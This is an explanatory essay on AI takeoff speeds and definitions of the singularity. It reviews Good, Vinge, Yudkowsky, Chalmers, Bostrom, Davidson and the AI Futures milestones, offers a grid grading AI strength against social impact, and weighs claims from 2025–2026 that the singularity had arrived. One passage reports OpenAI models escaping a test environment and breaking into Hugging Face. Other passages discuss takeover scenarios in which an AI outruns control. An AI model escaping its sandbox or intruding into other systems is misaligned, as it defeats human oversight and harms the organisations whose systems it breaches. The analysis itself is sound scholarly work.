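# Slow, moderate and hard AI takeoff: defining the speeds and grading the singularity

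## What "singularity" and "takeoff" mean

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which AI-driven change becomes too fast or too deep for people to predict or control by their previous methods. AI takeoff is narrower. It is the transition from a specified level of artificial intelligence, often human level, to a specified higher one, often far above any human. Writers call a takeoff slow, moderate or hard depending on how long the transition takes. "Singularity" is the older term and is defined much more loosely. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both claimed in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, and whether they were right depends a lot on which definition they meant.

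### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Accounts of the term "singularity" usually start with a remark by John von Neumann that survives only in Stanislaw Ulam's paraphrase. In *John von Neumann*, a memoir of his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The paraphrase contains no date or reference to thinking machines, and the sentence before it concerns a different worry of von Neumann's, that people might one day stop valuing abstract science.

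The statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the discussion with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and its successors could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

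This argument implies that machine intelligence would increase, but not how quickly. A machine that can design a better one might take an afternoon or thirty years to do it, and the successor might be 50% better or barely better. Good granted that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. If so, the gap between ordinary human ability and something far above it is small, at least when measured in money. This was a guess, in a paper that Good himself called speculative.

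Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularized the word "singularity". He used it in a 1983 magazine article and made a fuller case ten years later. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) describes a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", brought about by the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge thought such intelligence could come from a computer, a large network together with its users, a very close interface between person and machine, or biological improvement of the brain. He expected the change to be fast by analogy with the difference between animals and humans. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection works, while humans can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought minds that ran such simulations at much higher speed would be as far beyond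 humans as humans are beyond animals.

Vinge also described how the singularity might never happen. If nobody automated the design work needed for better hardware, he wrote, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably remember the period as a golden age and the end of progress. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

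The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the emphasis from minds to technology in general. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which defines the singularity as a "future period" of technological change so rapid, and so deep in its impact, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil says the key idea is that human technology grows exponentially. He thus treats the singularity as a period, where Vinge treated it as an event. The entry on the subject at the discussion forum LessWrong gives Kurzweil's date as 2045.

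### Three schools and three components

By 2007, people were mixing these ideas together in popular discussion, which annoyed Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk. Yudkowsky (2007) separated them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, which he associates with Kurzweil, is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, which allow fairly precise dates for future inventions. The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds smarter than ours will make a future different in kind from anything human brains have produced. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a mind requires being at least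 as smart as it is. For example, one would have to play chess as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it will move.

The intelligence explosion school descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in it. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this loop resembles a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until minds vastly more powerful than human ones exist. Good's argument did not include that average. The strong claim still doesn't specify how long each round of the loop takes, and a chain reaction with ten years between rounds would be slow.

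Yudkowsky's main point is that although the core claims support one another, the strong claims are incompatible. Suppose someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Believers in the strong event horizon view must object that nobody can forecast anything beyond that arrival, while believers in the strong intelligence explosion must object that progress would by then be far ahead of the old trend.

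The computer scientist Amnon Eden found more agreement. He had edited, with colleagues, a 2013 collection in which proponents and critics answered one another, and Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, concluded that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three characteristics. One is acceleration, meaning growth at an increasing pace in some quantity. Another is discontinuity, a turning point in history past which people cannot foresee events, much as nobody can see into a black hole. The remaining one is superintelligence, which for Eden means minds so far above ours that IQ tests lose their meaning. (The definition he and his colleagues gave in 2013 had left superintelligence implicit.)

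The two findings are compatible if we read Eden's components as a summary of only the core claims, not the strong ones. Eden reports that one dissenter, the physicist Eric Chaisson, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank the coming step above earlier leaps in complexity on a cosmic scale.

The same events can count as a singularity under one definition and not under another. Suppose that between 2030 and 2050 human researchers, helped by AI that is never more than a capable assistant, master fusion power, halt ageing and automate most of the world's factories. Work, family and politics in 2050 would be unrecognisable to someone from 2030. This is a singularity according to the von Neumann remark that Ulam reported, and it fits Kurzweil's wording well enough. Vinge would not call it one. He thought that von Neumann had only "normal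 progress" in mind, and wrote that without superhuman intellect the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Eden's formula also excludes the case, because it involves no superintelligence. This is a little awkward, since Eden takes von Neumann's words as the canonical statement of discontinuity.

Eden found that "singularity" is ambiguous in another way. Some writers expect the superintelligence to be a machine, while others expect it to be enhanced human beings. He thinks much of the public dispute comes from confusing the two. Writers on AI use "takeoff" to refer to the machine version.

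### Human level, superintelligence and the loop between them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. Some definitions of each term are stricter than others, and the differences matter when measuring how long a takeoff takes.

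*The Singularity*, by the philosopher Chalmers (2010), gives one of the more careful sets of definitions. It uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower bar than the professional standard. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. A system that narrowly outdid every living scientist would be AI+ but far short of AI++.

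Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research better, might carry AI from one of these levels to the next. When this loop makes progress accelerate rapidly, the result is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense, which Chalmers takes as the core meaning of "singularity". He distinguishes this from a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and from a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity.

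The loop can involve hardware as well as software. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes AI that improves AI software, AI that improves chip technology, and AI that improves chip production. Their time lags differ greatly, because each round of software improvement has to wait for a new model to be trained, while expanding chip production requires building factories. The loop could therefore run quickly or slowly, depending on which parts of it AI can take over.

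Recursive self-improvement is also distinct from a hard takeoff, although people often mention them together. The introductory site AISafety.info notes that either can occur without the other. Human researchers might improve AI by a leap large enough to make recursive self-improvement unnecessary for a hard takeoff, a possibility Yudkowsky has come to take seriously. And self-improvement could be gradual, or at least begin that way.

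### Takeoff and timeline

A timeline is how long it will be until AI reaches a given level, and takeoff speed is how fast AI improves after that. A long timeline can have a hard takeoff, as it would if AGI arrived in 2060 and superintelligence followed within a week. If AGI arrives in 2028 and superintelligence only in 2075, the timeline is short but the takeoff is slow.

People easily conflate timelines with takeoff, partly because the founding texts put them side by side. Vinge opens his abstract with a timeline, predicting the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. His next sentence, that the human era would end "shortly after", is about takeoff. Chalmers separates the two more formally, in an argument with three premises: there will be AI before long, AI+ will come soon after AI, and AI++ will come soon after AI+. The first premise is about timelines and the other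 two are about takeoff. He lets "before long" mean within centuries and "soon after" mean within decades. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, lack of will or deliberate prevention gets in the way.

Both of Chalmers's time limits are deliberately cautious. He thinks "within years" would be a reasonable reading of "soon after", and adds that some people would say days for the last step. Even under the cautious limits, two steps of a few decades each could put half a century or more between human-level AI and superintelligence. Chalmers would still call this a singularity, so an intelligence explosion in his sense can be a slow takeoff.

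Keeping the terms separate also helps in judging old forecasts. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century. Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 in a 1996 essay that he later marked obsolete. Neither happened by the predicted date. These misses count against both men's judgment of timelines, and perhaps against extrapolating from computer hardware, a method Chalmers criticised in Yudkowsky's case. They are very little evidence about how quickly AI would improve after reaching human level, because it had not reached that level by either date.

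### Four choices behind any takeoff speed

The terms "hard" and "soft" takeoff are too imprecise for much of this discussion because they combine duration, smoothness and mechanism. The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, follows common usage in describing a hard takeoff as a swift and radical passage from AGI to superintelligence that ruptures history, and a soft one as slower and more incremental, with machines that never enter exponential cycles of self-improvement. But speed and smoothness can vary separately. AISafety.info points out that a takeoff can be continuous throughout and still end up very fast.

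Defining a takeoff's speed requires deciding which quantity to measure, when the interval starts and ends, and which durations separate labels such as "slow" and "hard".

Choosing the quantity to measure is hard. Intelligence is the obvious candidate, and Chalmers assumes a measure that assigns every system a value, though he concedes that someone might deny that any such measure exists. Eden's view of IQ tests implies that they stop working at the level of intelligence where a takeoff is supposed to end. Other quantities that Eden found in the literature include computing power per dollar, rates of economic growth and the total output of goods and services. These need not change together. AI could become far more capable in a year while economic output barely changed.

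The choice of starting point alone can change whether a takeoff counts as slow, moderate or hard. If AI matched the average human in 2030, matched professionals in nearly all cognitive work in 2055, and reached superintelligence in 2056, the takeoff would last 26 years measured from Chalmers's bar for "AI", the average human, but one year measured from the professional standard. The end point matters too. The takeoff may be short if it ends when AI first surpasses the most intelligent human, but it may last decades longer if it ends only when the gap between AI and that human is like the gap between that human and a mouse.

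The thresholds between slow, moderate and hard takeoff are a matter of convention. The most convenient defaults are the philosopher Nick Bostrom's durations of decades to centuries for slow, months to years for moderate, and minutes to days for hard, which he calls "fast". Transpolitica includes a time limit in its definition of the singularity, which may last perhaps a decade at most once under way. A seven-year transition would be quick enough to count as a singularity on that definition, and would be a moderate takeoff by Bostrom's durations.

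## Grading the singularity by AI strength and social impact

People who say that the singularity has begun usually mean that some of its features are present and others are still missing. An informal name for this stage is "proto-singularity", which has no settled definition or recognised author. The term is useful only if we can tell which features are present. One way to do this is to grade the strength of the AI and the speed of the social change it causes on separate scales, instead of asking a yes-or-no question.

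Eden noted that writers disagree about whether the singularity is an event or a period, and whether there have been others before it. He thought the lack of consensus on such basic questions casts doubt on whether the notion is coherent. Grading AI strength and social impact on separate scales can't create a consensus, but people who define "singularity" differently could still agree on where the world stands on each scale.

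A related idea is the "brink of Singularity". In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) say that nobody knows whether a singularity will happen or what it would be like, and that being on its brink is more informative than speculation about the singularity itself. A brink comes before the event, whereas a proto-singularity would already contain part of it.

### How strong the AI is

The strength scale needs at least one fixed point, and human level is the obvious choice. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) uses it to define a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence. In a strong singularity, machine intelligence approaches infinity in finite time. If A(t) is the level of AI at time t, then A(t) grows without limit as t approaches some date n. A strong singularity always includes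 a weak one, because anything that grows without limit passes the human level.

A weak singularity can happen without a strong one. Kendiukhov points out that AI could overtake people even if it improved linearly or more slowly. A strong singularity requires growth that accelerates so sharply that it would become infinite by a certain date. Exponential growth doesn't qualify, because it remains finite on every date, however large it gets. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) quibbles that the technological singularity is not a mathematical singularity, and notes that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. By Kendiukhov's definitions, these proponents are predicting a weak singularity.

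Kendiukhov gives an example of how far apart the two might be. Suppose human intelligence starts out 100 times ahead of AI, and AI improves at the pace of computer processors, which he takes to double in performance every 18 months. AI then catches up in about ten years. After that, AI replaces people in doing the engineering, so its growth depends on its own rising intelligence, which goes to infinity a little over two years later. These numbers only illustrate the model. Processor speed is a crude measure of intelligence, and Kendiukhov accepts that physical limits would keep any real AI from reaching infinity. The highest step on his scale that a real system could reach is therefore superintelligence, short of the strong end.

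Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed finer steps in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system's performance against that of people, from "emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person) through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman" (better than everyone). They rate generality separately, so a chess program can be superhuman at its one task without being close to AGI.

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney, reject the idea of a strength scale, saying there is "no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, they think AI vastly exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so asking which is more intelligent makes no sense. This is a good objection to a single score such as Kendiukhov's A. It is a weaker objection to a scale that counts how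 many kinds of cognitive work AI does better than professionals, because such a count requires no overall ranking of humans and AI. The count will be rough, since it depends on which tasks are listed. But the choice of tasks matters less as AI approaches superintelligence, because a superintelligence would outperform professionals at nearly everything on any list.

### How fast society changes

Social impact needs its own scale because AI can become stronger without the world changing at the same rate. In *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Sarma (2017) wrote that takeoff speed is the rate at which the AI's level of intelligence changes, not the rate at which people see the world around them change. He thought the phrase "intelligence explosion" had misled people into picturing a rapid takeoff as a massive upheaval that individuals and society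 struggle to handle.

Sarma also claimed that a hard takeoff would be less disruptive than a soft one, provided that people had designed the first systems correctly. More intelligent systems would act with more information and skill, so their changes would be more precise and better thought out. He acknowledged that this depends heavily on the proviso. The claim also concerns how well AI would make changes, not how fast. A superintelligence with good values might reorganise an economy within a month without hurting anyone, and that would still be very fast social change. The distinction between the AI's speed and society's speed holds without the extra claim.

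Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside AI companies could take far longer to transform daily life, because companies have to redesign how they work, governments have to develop expertise, and workers have to decide when to trust the systems. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (2019) also looks beyond the initial technical achievement. Its definition of a technological singularity requires that AGI exist and that somebody replicate it and make it visible, so a single hidden AGI would not qualify.

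Society can also change before the AI does. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, distinguishes the technological singularity, a threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", a break in social life that people bring about because they expect the technological one. The mechanism is the same as in a bank run. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if its finances were sound. People who believe that superintelligence is coming may likewise vote, protest, invest or pass laws accordingly, whether or not the belief is true. Jedlička adds that the expectation can be self-defeating, because fear of superintelligence may lead governments to stop AI development. The social singularity then happens without the technological one.

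Jedlička's argument is theoretical, and he describes his historical analogies as mainly heuristic. In his account, a social singularity requires a response powerful enough to redirect how people develop, deploy or govern AI, so protest or delay alone is not enough. Still, the possibility matters for the impact scale, which has to count changes that come from expecting AI as well as from using it. Jedlička is mostly concerned with expectation. If a ministry replaces its clerks with AI because the software works well, that is diffusion, the spread of a capability into daily life. It would count on the impact scale without being part of a social singularity.

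Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in the United States, the European Union and China, because their laws, welfare systems and politics differ so much. A position on the impact scale would have to be either a world average or specific to one country.

### A grid of strength and impact

The grid below is only an illustration. Its rows are levels of AI strength, and its columns show how long AI takes to change work, government and daily life beyond recognition. A change counts as fast if it takes ten years or less, the limit in Transpolitica's definition of the singularity.

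| | Slow impact (more than ten years) | Fast impact (ten years or less) |
|---|---|---|
| AI below human level overall | AI helps to prove theorems and write software, but most people's jobs and public services in 2045 resemble those of today. No singularity. | AI no stronger than today's takes over most routine work in banks, law firms and ministries within four years. Could be called a proto-singularity. |
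| AI at or somewhat above human level | AGI needs so much computing power that only a few laboratories can run it, and most people feel its effects thirty years later. Could be called a proto-singularity. | Companies run millions of copies of an AGI, which do most office work within five years. A singularity in the weak sense. |
| Superintelligence | A government keeps a superintelligence in a sealed facility and releases one carefully checked invention each year. Could be called a proto-singularity. | A superintelligence redesigns medicine, industry and government within a year. A singularity on almost any definition. |

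The verdicts in the grid depend on two features: AI that at least matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and fast social change. A case with both is a singularity of some kind, and a case with exactly one can reasonably be called a "proto-singularity". The top right cell also includes cases in which hardly anybody uses AI. For example, voters in many countries might become convinced that superintelligence is two years away, and their governments might close the data centres, take over the AI companies and put the economy on an emergency footing. Society would then have changed fast without any advance in AI, which would be a social singularity in Jedlička's sense.

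The grid does not show takeoff speed, which is how fast AI moves down the rows. Going from human level to superintelligence in three days would therefore be a hard takeoff even if AI stayed in the left column. Sarma's distinction amounts to saying that AI can move down a row without its social impact increasing.

The boundaries are conventions, and moving them changes how cases are classified. In the earlier example, AI assistants help people to master fusion power, halt ageing and automate factories between 2030 and 2050. The change takes twenty years, so this case belongs in the top left cell and does not count as a singularity. With a limit of 25 years, the same case would be in the top right cell and could be called a proto-singularity.

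### The claims of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman made the most careful of the recent claims in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that existing AI tools would help researchers build better AI systems, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He added that this was not the same as an AI updating its own code with complete autonomy. TechRadar quoted his line that the singularity "happens bit by bit", and Fortune (2025) placed him in the slow, or at least "slowish", takeoff camp. Altman also remarked that the approach to superintelligence had so far been much less weird than it seemed it should be.

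Altman's description fits the top left cell, since AI was below human level overall and daily life had not changed much. By the rule above, this was not even a proto-singularity. But Altman was impressed by the beginnings of the self-improvement loop, which neither scale measures. One could add a third scale for how much of AI research AI does by itself. There is a case for leaving it out, because the loop matters mainly as a cause of stronger AI, which will appear in the rows. Without it, however, the grid gives no early warning. AI might do 90% of AI research while still in the top row, a few months before leaving it.

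The claims became bolder in 2026. Elon Musk posted in January that we had entered the singularity and, according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock*, that 2026 was its year. Altman later said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) dates his remark to 25 July. Around the same time, Musk repeated his own claim, and Axios quoted his reason, that AI is "already superhuman at many things".

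AI that is superhuman at many things can still be in the top row, since it has to beat people at nearly everything to leave it. Altman's podcast remark is harder to place because he named no new capability. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, called the remark "a claim about a word" and noted that Altman had been more careful in his essay.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used a weaker phrase in May, when he said that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". According to Shivam, he also described the current progress of AI agents as a dress rehearsal for the event. Hassabis was predicting where AI is heading but claiming very little about its present strength. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had said in March that AGI had effectively already arrived. If he was right, AI is in the middle row. The Week reports that Huang later dismissed talk of the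 singularity as speculative and "made up". His two positions are consistent if AGI can exist without a runaway loop or a social upheaval, as in the middle left cell.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in October that it was evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity" in his introduction to the newsletter *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). The same page includes a lecture he had given at a meeting of the International Monetary Fund, in which he made the stronger, unqualified claim that the singularity is here.

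Clark used "singularity" to mean a future that researchers and novelists have long forecast, in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. He cited AI's contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, its use in designing viruses and identifying drug candidates, and its growing ability to run laboratory equipment. He quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's sentence begins with greater-than-human intelligence driving progress, while Clark's evidence concerns AI that augments researchers and sometimes works autonomously at the frontier of a field. Clark's claim is about the pace of science, which can speed up well before offices, hospitals and ministries do. He expected much of the acceleration to come in the next few years. His evidence supports the top row, and he forecasts that the world will move to the right.

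Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January and that they had been "operating on that basis" since. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that a surge of new and fast-growing businesses impressed Stripe. The letter is a small example of the behaviour Jedlička describes, in which people act as if they had already crossed the threshold. But a change in one company's planning is much smaller than a break in social life, and the Collisons were also reacting to changes they could see in their own data.

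By late November, the claims rested on newer results. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) said the threshold "has clearly been crossed", but granted that human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results. Its evidence included what it called a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. A day later, Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) called it only a claimed proof. Even a correct proof would leave AI in the top row, because a system can be extraordinary at mathematics and still fail at much of what professionals do. It would be strong evidence of how uneven AI's abilities are.

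### What the critics replied

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined the term. He went through several definitions and argued that the world meets none of them: people have not merged with computers, they can still see some way into the future, and AI is nowhere near Good's ultraintelligent machine. On the last point, he cited a bet he had made 18 months earlier with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which listed ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. By his count, current AI could do at most two.

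He also denied that AI was beyond human control. Days before Altman's remark, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. James Barrat, an author who has long warned about AI, told Business Insider that he agreed with Altman because the breach showed that AI had "slipped from our control". Marcus replied that a person at OpenAI launched the test, that a physical firewall would have stopped the break-in, and that people can still shut these systems off if they want to. In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft similarly blamed the breach on incompetence in setting up the test.

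Marcus is right that one escape does not amount to a general loss of control. His point about shutting the systems off is weaker than it looks, because he adds that greed is the main reason nobody does it. If companies could shut the systems off but never will, people have less control in practice than in principle. The grid cannot settle this dispute, because neither of its scales measures control.

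Shivam reports that Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Business Insider that he does not believe the world has reached the threshold and does not think Altman believes it either. Russell cited Altman's own forecast, made only a month earlier, that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI does not yet do that much, the loop that Good described is not running without people. This argument is effective against the claim that a full intelligence explosion is under way, but weaker against Altman's "larval" version, which allowed from the start for people doing most of the work.

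Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, and thought that current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience as they work. In remarks that The Week quotes, he compared using them to having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". This lack of continual learning is a reason to keep AI in the top row, because much professional work depends on what people have learned over months in a particular job.

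Riemer and Peter made a related argument, which DT Next's *AI hype* gives at length. They pointed out that OpenAI's models learned nothing from breaking into Hugging Face, because a model's internal settings stay fixed while it runs. They concluded that today's AI lacks both recursive self-improvement and intelligence that exceeds ours, the two features of a singularity. They are right that a running model doesn't rewrite itself, but Good's loop doesn't need it to, because one AI can help to design and train the next. The loop is incomplete because people still play a role in choosing the goals, starting the training runs and checking the results.

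On this evidence, AI in late 2026 belongs in the top row. Even the people who announced the singularity mostly described AI that is superhuman at some things but still under human direction. The column is harder to determine. Kahn describes early signs of a changing economy, while Marcus points to employers who are quietly rehiring the staff they thought AI could replace. A few months of either would be weak evidence about the next ten years. However impressive the mathematics was, 2026 could fairly be called part of a proto-singularity only if the change turns out to be fast.

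### Objections to grading

Grading might make it too easy to declare a singularity. Fortune (2026) noticed this problem in Altman's gradual version. If the transformation can begin while people remain in control and daily life seems normal, then every new capability could count as a sign that it has arrived. This is roughly what happened in 2026. Musk and the Collisons dated the beginning to January, Altman spoke of "now" in July, and VentureBeat said in November that we had already passed the threshold. None of these claims could easily be proved wrong, because none specified a threshold that could be tested.

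Someone who places a year on the grid commits to more than someone who only uses the word "singularity". Putting 2026 in the top right cell means predicting that AI will change work and government beyond recognition by about 2036, even if it gets no stronger, and that could turn out to be false. Choosing the middle row means claiming that AI already matches professionals at nearly all cognitive work, which other people can check. When Marcus called Hassabis's "foothills" the safer description, he was in effect preferring the smaller claim, and the grid makes it easier to see which one that is.

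The objection does succeed against the word "proto-singularity" itself, because three quite different cells share it. A sealed superintelligence and a wave of office automation would require completely different government responses, and calling them both proto-singularities hides this. The prefix also suggests that a full singularity will follow, which the grid doesn't show. AI could transform office work in four years and then stop improving for thirty. It is more informative to name the row and column, and to use the label only as shorthand.

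Another objection is that an event horizon has no degrees. It is the boundary around a black hole from within which nothing can escape, and an object is either past it or not. If the singularity resembles a black hole, "30% of a singularity" makes no sense. Altman used the metaphor in 2025 when he wrote that we were "past the event horizon", and Clark titled his lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*. It is unclear how seriously to take the physics. *Is This the Singularity?*, an essay on the metaphor, suggests that Vinge may have meant only that superhuman intelligence would warp human life somewhat as a black hole warps spacetime.

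Even a strict analogy would leave room for degrees, because a sharp boundary can lie on a smooth scale. As a rowing boat drifts towards a waterfall, the current strengthens gradually and measurably, but at some point the rower can no longer get back. Altman's claims that we are past the horizon and that the singularity happens bit by bit are compatible in the same way, because change can be gradual on both sides of a point of no return.

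The grid can show how strong AI is and how fast society is changing, but not whether people could still turn back. Similarly, a rower can't tell from the current alone whether they can still reach the bank, because that also depends on their strength and their distance from it. Bostrom told Business Insider that someone who falls into a black hole would glide over the horizon while everything still seemed the same, and that it may be equally impossible to tell from the inside when the world enters the singularity. If he is right, a position in the top left cell is good evidence that the singularity has not yet had much effect, but much weaker evidence that people could still prevent it.

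## Setting the start, the end and the thresholds

Writers on AI have proposed more than ten definitions of takeoff. The definitions differ in whose progress counts, what to measure, how to measure time, and where the interval starts and ends.

In Yudkowsky's version of a hard takeoff, known as "foom", a single AI becomes so competent so quickly that the rest of the world can no longer control it. The economist Robin Hanson replied that no single project is likely to get so far ahead. His view is sometimes called "slow takeoff", although he disputed how concentrated the progress would be rather than how fast, and argued that AI could make the world economy double in size within months.

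Writers also disagree about what to measure. Bostrom tracks the intelligence of machines, while the AI researcher Paul Christiano tracks world output. Tobias Baumann, who writes about long-term risks from AI, suggested measuring the share of world economic activity that comes from autonomous AI systems. He thought AI would probably surpass people in some fields long before others, so there might be no identifiable moment when it reaches human level.

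Baumann also pointed out that a takeoff need not be measured in calendar time. "Economic time" adjusts for how fast the economy is growing, and "political time" for how fast society is changing. In economic time, one year of 30% growth might count for as much as nine years of 3% growth, so a takeoff that looks short on the calendar could be long by this measure.

Bostrom, the researcher Tom Davidson and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, all measure takeoff by what AI can do and in calendar time. They would still report different takeoff lengths for the same events, because they set the start and end at different levels of AI capability.

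### Bostrom's three bands

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He based these bands on what people could do in the time available. According to Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's summary of the chapter, a slow takeoff leaves people enough time to adapt and respond. Governments could react to each development, and developers could test one system before building a slightly more powerful one. A moderate takeoff leaves time for some response, but not enough to be confident that it will work. A fast takeoff leaves no time to respond, so everything depends on preparations already in place. Bostrom wrote that "nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost".

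These reasons explain why the bands are so wide. No parliament can pass a considered law in ten minutes or in two days, so both fall in the same band. The bands also leave gaps. A takeoff of three weeks is longer than "days" usually suggests and shorter than "months", and one of fifteen years is long for "years" but falls short of "decades". Bostrom's reasoning suggests that three weeks is nearer to fast, because it is enough time for an emergency order to close data centres but not for much else. His reasoning is less helpful for fifteen years. That is long enough to negotiate a treaty and train a generation of regulators, but whether this would be an adequate response depends on what the AI is like.

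Bostrom's end point is "strong superintelligence", which he defined as intelligence vastly greater than that of present-day humanity combined. *Superintelligence 6*, a set of reading-group notes on the same chapter, lists the stages he pictured before it. Machine intelligence passes human level and then reaches "crossover", where most of its further improvement comes from the AI itself. Later, a single system becomes as capable as all of human civilization. Summaries often shorten the end point to "superintelligence", which most people take to mean AI far better than the best individual humans, a much lower threshold.

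### Davidson's interval

Davidson, in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defined takeoff as starting earlier, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and ending when it could readily automate 100%. That end point is roughly human-level AI, so his interval stops about where Bostrom's begins. He chose this interval because he thought the more important disagreement was about the transition to human-level AI from AI that is below human level but already has huge effects.

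A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the human brain does. This covers nearly all office work and parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what they see under a sink. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. Using a single year stops the weights from shifting as AI makes some kinds of work cheaper, but it leaves out new tasks, including those that AI creates.

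The words "could readily" add two conditions. It must be profitable for organisations to do the engineering and reorganise the work so that AI can take over the task. They must also be able to finish these changes within a year if they make them a priority. For example, if an AI can process insurance claims and an insurer could profitably switch to it within a year, the task counts even if no insurer has switched. The task does not count yet if switching would take four years of rebuilding old databases.

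"Automate" is also stronger than "perform". AI can perform a task if it is good enough to do it. It can automate the task only if there is also the computing power to run enough copies to replace everyone who does it now. If an AI matched good lawyers but needed so much computing power that the world's chips could run only ten thousand copies, it could perform legal work but not automate it.

Davidson calls 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% would be too low, because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might be enough to reach it, and 50% too high, because AI might already be transforming the world by then. He checked the figure against world output of about $100 trillion a year, roughly half of which pays for human labour. Automating a fifth of that labour would be worth about $10 trillion a year. Based on estimates of the size of the AI market, he put the share that AI could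 readily automate at the time below 1%.

A small change of wording can move this starting point. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* paraphrases it as AI that can automate 20% of jobs. But AI that could do a fifth of the work in every job, and no job completely, would meet Davidson's threshold and fall far short of the paraphrase.

The measured length of takeoff depends on which tasks are counted, even when the percentages stay the same. Davidson's simulations gave a median takeoff of 2.9 years for tasks across the whole economy and 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research. Many of the simulations assume that research is easier to automate than other work. In those simulations, AI reaches 20% of research tasks earlier, while people still do most of the work of improving AI, so takeoff measured by research tasks lasts longer.

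### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path into more steps. Its authors mostly avoid the term "AGI", because people define it in so many ways, and use five milestones with narrower definitions. This is how they worded them in December 2025, slightly condensed:

| Milestone | Definition |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Fully automates an AGI project's coding work, replacing its entire coding staff |
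| Superhuman AI researcher | Fully automates AI research and development, making all human researchers obsolete |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Is ahead of the project's top human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

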